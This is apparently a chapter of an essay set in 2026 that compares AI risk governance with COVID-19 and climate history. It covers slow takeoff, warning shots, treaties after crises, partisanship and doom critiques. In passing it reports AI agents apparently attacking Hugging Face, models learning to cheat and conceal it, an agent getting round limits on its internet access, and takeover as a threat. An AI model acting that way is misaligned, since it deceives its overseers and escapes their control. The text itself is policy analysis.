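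Meanwhile, AISI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that OpenAI had shelved in September. The 2023 commitments are a discouraging precedent for the new ones becoming law. President Biden followed them within months with an executive order that bound companies, but his successor revoked it fifteen months later.

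## How far climate and pandemics resemble AI

After the AI incidents of 2026, companies and governments quickly made promises but bound themselves to very little. Some people in AI safety had expected this response for years because they had watched governments handle COVID-19. Climate campaigners have also offered their history as a guide. These histories are useful only to the extent that AI resembles a virus or a warming planet, and the people who drew the comparisons were often the first to list the differences.

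### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

In 2020 AI safety researchers were debating whether advanced AI would arrive suddenly or gradually, in a "slow takeoff." Paul Christiano defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff sounds safer because people would live with weaker systems first.

In a slow AI takeoff, people can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether they would use these advantages in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She argued that governments had the same advantages with COVID-19 and most wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month to buy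 protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed it as "just like the flu", so governments that wanted to act in time had to risk appearing to overreact.

Krakovna expected AI to follow the same pattern, because people could keep dismissing each advance as not real AI. She doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first. She called the post fairly speculative, and South Korea's response shows that some governments do learn. She was later encouraged that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She thought small AI disasters might likewise give institutions useful practice, at least for later disasters of a similar kind.

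Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, replied that AI differs from a pandemic in ways that make its risks easier to manage. People can decide whether to build and release an AI system, whereas they cannot stop new viruses from appearing. This is an advantage, but a company that expects its rivals to continue may not feel free to stop, as Anthropic explained when it dropped its promise to pause.

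Shah also thought there would be more time. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough if governments had several years to decide about AI. The pace was similar in 2026, when the White House accord came about eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the accord was voluntary. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, governments have much less time than Shah assumed.

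Shah also expected the underlying causes of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, to stay much the same as systems grew more powerful, so researchers could find and fix them in weaker systems. He thought COVID-19, by contrast, had brought unfamiliar problems. Krakovna answered that officials could easily have predicted the shortage of protective equipment, and Shah conceded that governments had also handled known problems badly. Whether he is right about misalignment remains an open question, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about it with people who expect researchers to learn from small failures.

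Another critic thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff. Krakovna agreed that the match was uncertain. She thought the response in 2020 was a better guide to AI that transforms the world within months, and the neglect before 2020 a better guide to AI that takes years to do so. The neglect is more troubling because it shows what governments did when they had plenty of time, as Britain had after Exercise Cygnus.

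### Would a warning shot change anything?

In 2022, Nate Soares argued against the hope, common in AI safety, that a limited disaster will persuade governments to act. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have begun with a laboratory accident, yet governments did not agree to ban this research. Soares pointed out that only a few researchers wanted to continue it and that no large industry depended on it. He argued that if governments couldn't stop that, they would not stop AI research, which has enormous economic forces behind it.

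COVID-19 was a clear warning about pandemics but not about laboratories, which weakens the argument. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory was involved, so officials had no agreed cause to act on. By 2025 the US government also seemed inclined to stop funding such laboratory research, as Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledge in a note to *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book.

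Others in AI safety replied that COVID-19 is only one case, and that governments sometimes manage a hard task while failing at an easier one. They suggested examples of successful restraint, including chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Most of these examples support Soares's argument as much as they weaken it. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value to the major powers, and manufacturers had found substitutes for CFCs. Governments seem to ban things most easily when nobody badly wants them, and companies and armies badly want AI.

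Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample, because many countries had reasons to want them but only about nine have them. However, the United States and the Soviet Union kept that number low by restraining smaller countries, not themselves. A ban on dangerous AI would have to restrain the leading countries' own companies.

A warning shot can also change what researchers study and what companies are willing to do, even without government action. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in 2026, before any law required it, partly supports this.

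Another reason for Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism is that people may learn the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker system. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world needed a better AI to defend against pandemics.

They contrast AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of their seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

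Investigators learned more from the Hugging Face attack than this would suggest. METR worked out what the agents were probably trying to do. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal (2026) explained that the models could have learned to cheat and hide it because training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. This explains the tendency but doesn't identify a fault that engineers can repair. In September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access.

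Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor disaster could provoke a harsh response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government already supported one.

### When shocks have led to treaties

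A 2026 comparison of past crises identified five conditions that help a shock produce an international agreement:

- an institution that countries trust and that can draft rules quickly
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- political interests that point the same way
- a solution that is ready to use

| Crisis | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty | Almost all the harm stayed in the United States |
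| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN framework existed, and industry had substitutes |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed Europe, and the UN's nuclear agency could draft them |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force | Countries disputed the origin and protected their own interests |

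The Soviet Union already belonged to the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency, which had nuclear experts and lawyers whom both sides in the Cold War accepted. Severity alone was not enough, since the 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

The attack on Hugging Face met about two of the conditions. OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and many proposals were ready. But AI had no counterpart to the nuclear agency, the harm fell mainly on one company, and the US government rejected international control. The loose promises that followed were therefore to be expected. The conditions are at best a rough guide, because they overlap and come from a handful of well-documented cases.

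Nuclear history also suggests that a weak first response can be useful later. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded and paid for an institute that inspected their plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world modeled an international association on it. The White House accord's auditors could become a similar model, but the companies would first have to agree on common tests.

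### Climate campaigning as a long game

In 2023, soon after the letter asking for a six-month pause, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* for Second Thoughts. He found climate history encouraging. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they do now, and hardly anyone would have accepted a law requiring clean energy. Engineers made the technology cheaper while campaigners built organisations and earned politicians' trust. When Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, with hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy, many of its better details came from groups that had worked on climate policy for years. Newman wanted AI safety to spend its early years building similar groups and relationships.

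He noted several differences between AI and climate change. Clean energy can now beat fossil fuels on price, so people buy it even if they don't care about the climate, but he doubted that safe AI would ever be more profitable than unsafe AI. AI risk also has no agreed measure comparable to global temperature, and success may look like another year in which nothing happened. But AI safety measures would cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply, and many people in the AI industry admitted the danger, which few in the fossil fuel industry had done.

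Newman's advice depends on having time. Countries held the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and adopted the Paris Agreement 36 years later. In 2023 he thought the really serious risks from AI lay in the middle and long run, but by November 2026 some well-known forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher within about a year. Slow progress on climate is also still useful, because every tenth of a degree of warming prevented reduces the damage. Newman admitted in a footnote that delaying an AI apocalypse by a few years would not count as partial success. His plan suits people who, like Ord, give substantial weight to later dates. Organisations founded early would help in a crisis too, but the plan does not include steps for the next twelve months.

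*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by a climate campaigner, lists the climate movement's mistakes for the benefit of AI safety. They include the errors over deadlines and adaptation, and writing off China, which refused binding targets for years but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. That is a good reason to keep talking to Beijing, but weaker evidence that China would accept limits on AI, because selling solar panels is profitable and holding back AI would not be.

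The campaigner also thinks that climate advocates expected too much from crises. The essay follows the writer Roman Krznaric in treating a crisis as one of three ingredients of rapid change, along with workable ideas and a disruptive movement. AI safety had a crisis in July 2026 and has plenty of ideas, but it lacks a broad movement. Such a movement might not put loss of control first. In an Anthropic survey, 64% of people were concerned about losing jobs, while AI acting against human intentions ranked last among the concerns, at 27%.

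In *Governing the unprecedented*, Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, argued that climate experts already know how to govern a global risk under uncertainty and that AI specialists rarely consult them. A reader who worked on climate objected to this line of argument, writing that the parallels were interesting but mostly showed how hard it is to act wisely on a fast-moving political problem, and that they did not tell anyone in AI what to do differently.

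The reply was that the argument had been mostly diagnosis but did support some specific measures. Governments could make particular test results a legal condition for releasing a model. They could also design AI treaties with penalties for leaving, which the Paris Agreement lacks. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Campaigners could use the contacts in parliaments that climate groups have built over decades.

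These proposals address part of the objection. The trade measures are the most specific, and the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows why they might matter. But trade measures can only strengthen a treaty that enough large economies want to join, and neither the US nor China has agreed to limit what its companies build. Campaigners can start using climate groups' contacts without waiting for a treaty.

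### How environmentalism became partisan

In the 1980s both major American parties supported environmental protection, but today it is one of the country's most partisan issues. Jeffrey Heninger studied how that happened and drew lessons for other movements in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*.

Environmentalists allied with Democrats, above all Al Gore, without also courting rising Republicans. They and their allies then lost fights over badly designed proposals, which gave opponents something to rally against. The energy tax proposed in 1993 exempted favoured industries, and the Senate had unanimously rejected the Kyoto Protocol's approach before negotiators finished the treaty in 1997. Environmental groups later took liberal positions on unrelated issues, which made it harder to work with people who agreed with them only about the environment.

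Heninger blamed fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than he blamed campaigners, but campaigners can change only their own choices. He also thinks campaigners gave up on Republicans too soon. In 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism.

Nobody can test whether a different strategy would have worked in the 1990s, and Heninger warns against relying too heavily on one case. But he notes that climate policy remained less partisan in some European and East Asian countries, which suggests that the American outcome was not inevitable.

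AI safety can probably still avoid becoming a partisan issue. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) observed that many societies have come to associate alarm about the climate with the left and centre, and alarm about AI with the libertarian right, though he did not think these associations had fully solidified. By November 2026 the clearest American proposal to ban superintelligence came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, while President Trump preferred voluntary promises. If campaigners let the issue settle along these party lines, they may repeat the climate campaign's mistake of the 1990s with the same two parties.

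The advice to build a broad movement conflicts with Heninger's, because each new cause gives some people a reason to stay away. Newman's version of a big tent avoids part of this conflict. He would welcome anyone worried about any AI risk, from spam to extinction, but that is much narrower than a movement that also takes positions on abortion or foreign policy.

### The charge of recycled doom

Some critics make a less flattering comparison, saying that both movements keep predicting the end of the world. In Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism*, a former climate worrier compares environmentalists with the Millerites, tens of thousands of Americans who waited on hilltops on 22 October 1844 for Christ's return. In 2007, IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri said the world had five years to act, and in 2018 a UN report set a new date.

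Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation to the list, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* recalls that Greta Thunberg shared a post in 2018 which many people took to mean that the world had until 2023. In 2023, her opponents pointed out that everyone was still there. The essay finds the same mood in the AI warnings of 2026, but grants that the two issues differ enormously.

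The two writers who discussed Hugging Face in Breakthrough Journal have spent much of their careers criticising environmental alarm, and they are similarly suspicious of alarm about AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and they think new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. But they accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, and they worry that talk of extinction distracts from that danger.

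A long record of failed predictions is a good reason to be sceptical of the next one at first, but it can't show whether a particular danger is real. The Palladium essay concedes that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning. Some predictions failed because people acted on them. For example, the ozone layer survived partly because governments phased out 98% of the chemicals that were destroying it. The record is also biased for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

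The Breakthrough writers make a stronger point when they ask to see each step on the way to catastrophe. They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but might do so by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could take over factories to make the gases could not also use them to make warheads. This exposes a weakness in the study's reasoning but does not make the danger smaller, because an AI that could take over factories unnoticed would weaken the case for ruling out nuclear war.

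### The three dangers side by side

| | Climate change | Pandemics | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | About 0.25 °C a decade | Infections can double within days | The length of task that AI completes may double every four months |
| Visibility of harm | Gradual and measurable | Deaths follow infections by about three weeks | Few incidents so far, mostly reported by the companies responsible |
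| Reversibility | Temperatures can come down, but some losses are permanent | Outbreaks end, though the dead do not return | Companies have contained incidents so far, but a takeover could be permanent |
| Who profits from delay | Fossil fuel companies and users of cheap fuel | Few people, though governments save money beforehand | AI companies, their investors and the leading countries |
| Expert agreement | Strong on the cause | Strong that pandemics will come, weak on when | Weak on whether a catastrophe is likely |

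Experts disagree unusually widely about AI. Climate campaigners could tell politicians that 97% of scientists agreed with them. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford also describes a new project whose AI forecasting systems put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

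These figures can't both be right. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the second probability has to be at least as high as the first. Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), six researchers called claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and considered the companies' reckless expansion the bigger threat. Officials who wait for agreement on AI may therefore wait much longer than they had to for agreement on the climate.

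Industry's position also differs. Oil companies mostly denied the harm their products caused, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it. Newman counted this as an advantage. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the industry's warnings also advertise the power of its products, and that journalists treat developers as the only experts. Both points can be true, since an engineer may know a model better than any outsider while working for a company that gains from making it sound impressive.

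The case for delaying action is also more respectable for AI than for climate. As the campaigner in *Notes from the other existential risk* points out, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, but AI companies do hope for advances of that kind. The contrast is less sharp than that suggests, because cheap energy has lifted many people out of poverty. Still, people who want to slow AI have to answer patients hoping for new treatments as well as investors.

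The campaigner thinks AI may be easier to control in another respect, because billions of people emit greenhouse gases but only a handful of companies build frontier AI. This advantage may not last, because developers of open models have lately trailed the leaders by only four to seven months on some measures, and nobody can withdraw an open model once it is published.

Climate change can also do permanent damage, and Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* uses this to argue for strong action against even a small risk of catastrophe. The article calls AI "climate change on steroids" because some experts fear disaster within several years instead of decades.

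### What eighteen months of delay would mean

Agreeing on a rule in 18 months would be quick for a treaty. In November 2026, 18 months after adopting the Pandemic Agreement, countries had still not finished its missing annex.

If the planet warms by 0.25 °C a decade, it warms by about 0.04 °C in 18 months. Nobody would notice the difference, although the damage would last. People would emit 63 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in that time, at 42 billion tonnes a year, which is 15% of the budget that scientists calculated in 2018 for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C.

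AI time horizons grow exponentially. If they double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026, they grow about 23-fold in 18 months. Suppose a system can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, at a given success rate. Eighteen months later, its successor would complete tasks that take about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks, at the same rate. Officials who had drafted a rule for the first system would be applying it to the second.

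A virus that doubles every four days grows 23-fold in 18 days. The same arithmetic applies to AI time horizons, with months in place of days, so the week's delay that mattered so much in March 2020 corresponds to about seven months.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With the doubling time of five and a half months that Kokotajlo used before April, the increase over 18 months is roughly tenfold. Naam's records of real work at OpenAI suggested even slower growth, and no trend of this kind can continue for ever.

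A time horizon also does not measure harm, which depends on what people ask a system to do, what it can reach and whether it stays within its limits. A system that can complete tasks 23 times as long would not necessarily do 23 times as much damage. Harm might barely change over several doublings of the time horizon and then rise suddenly if a system became able to escape human control. Newman pointed out in 2023 that nobody knows where that threshold lies, so nobody can tell in advance whether a particular 18-month delay would be harmless.
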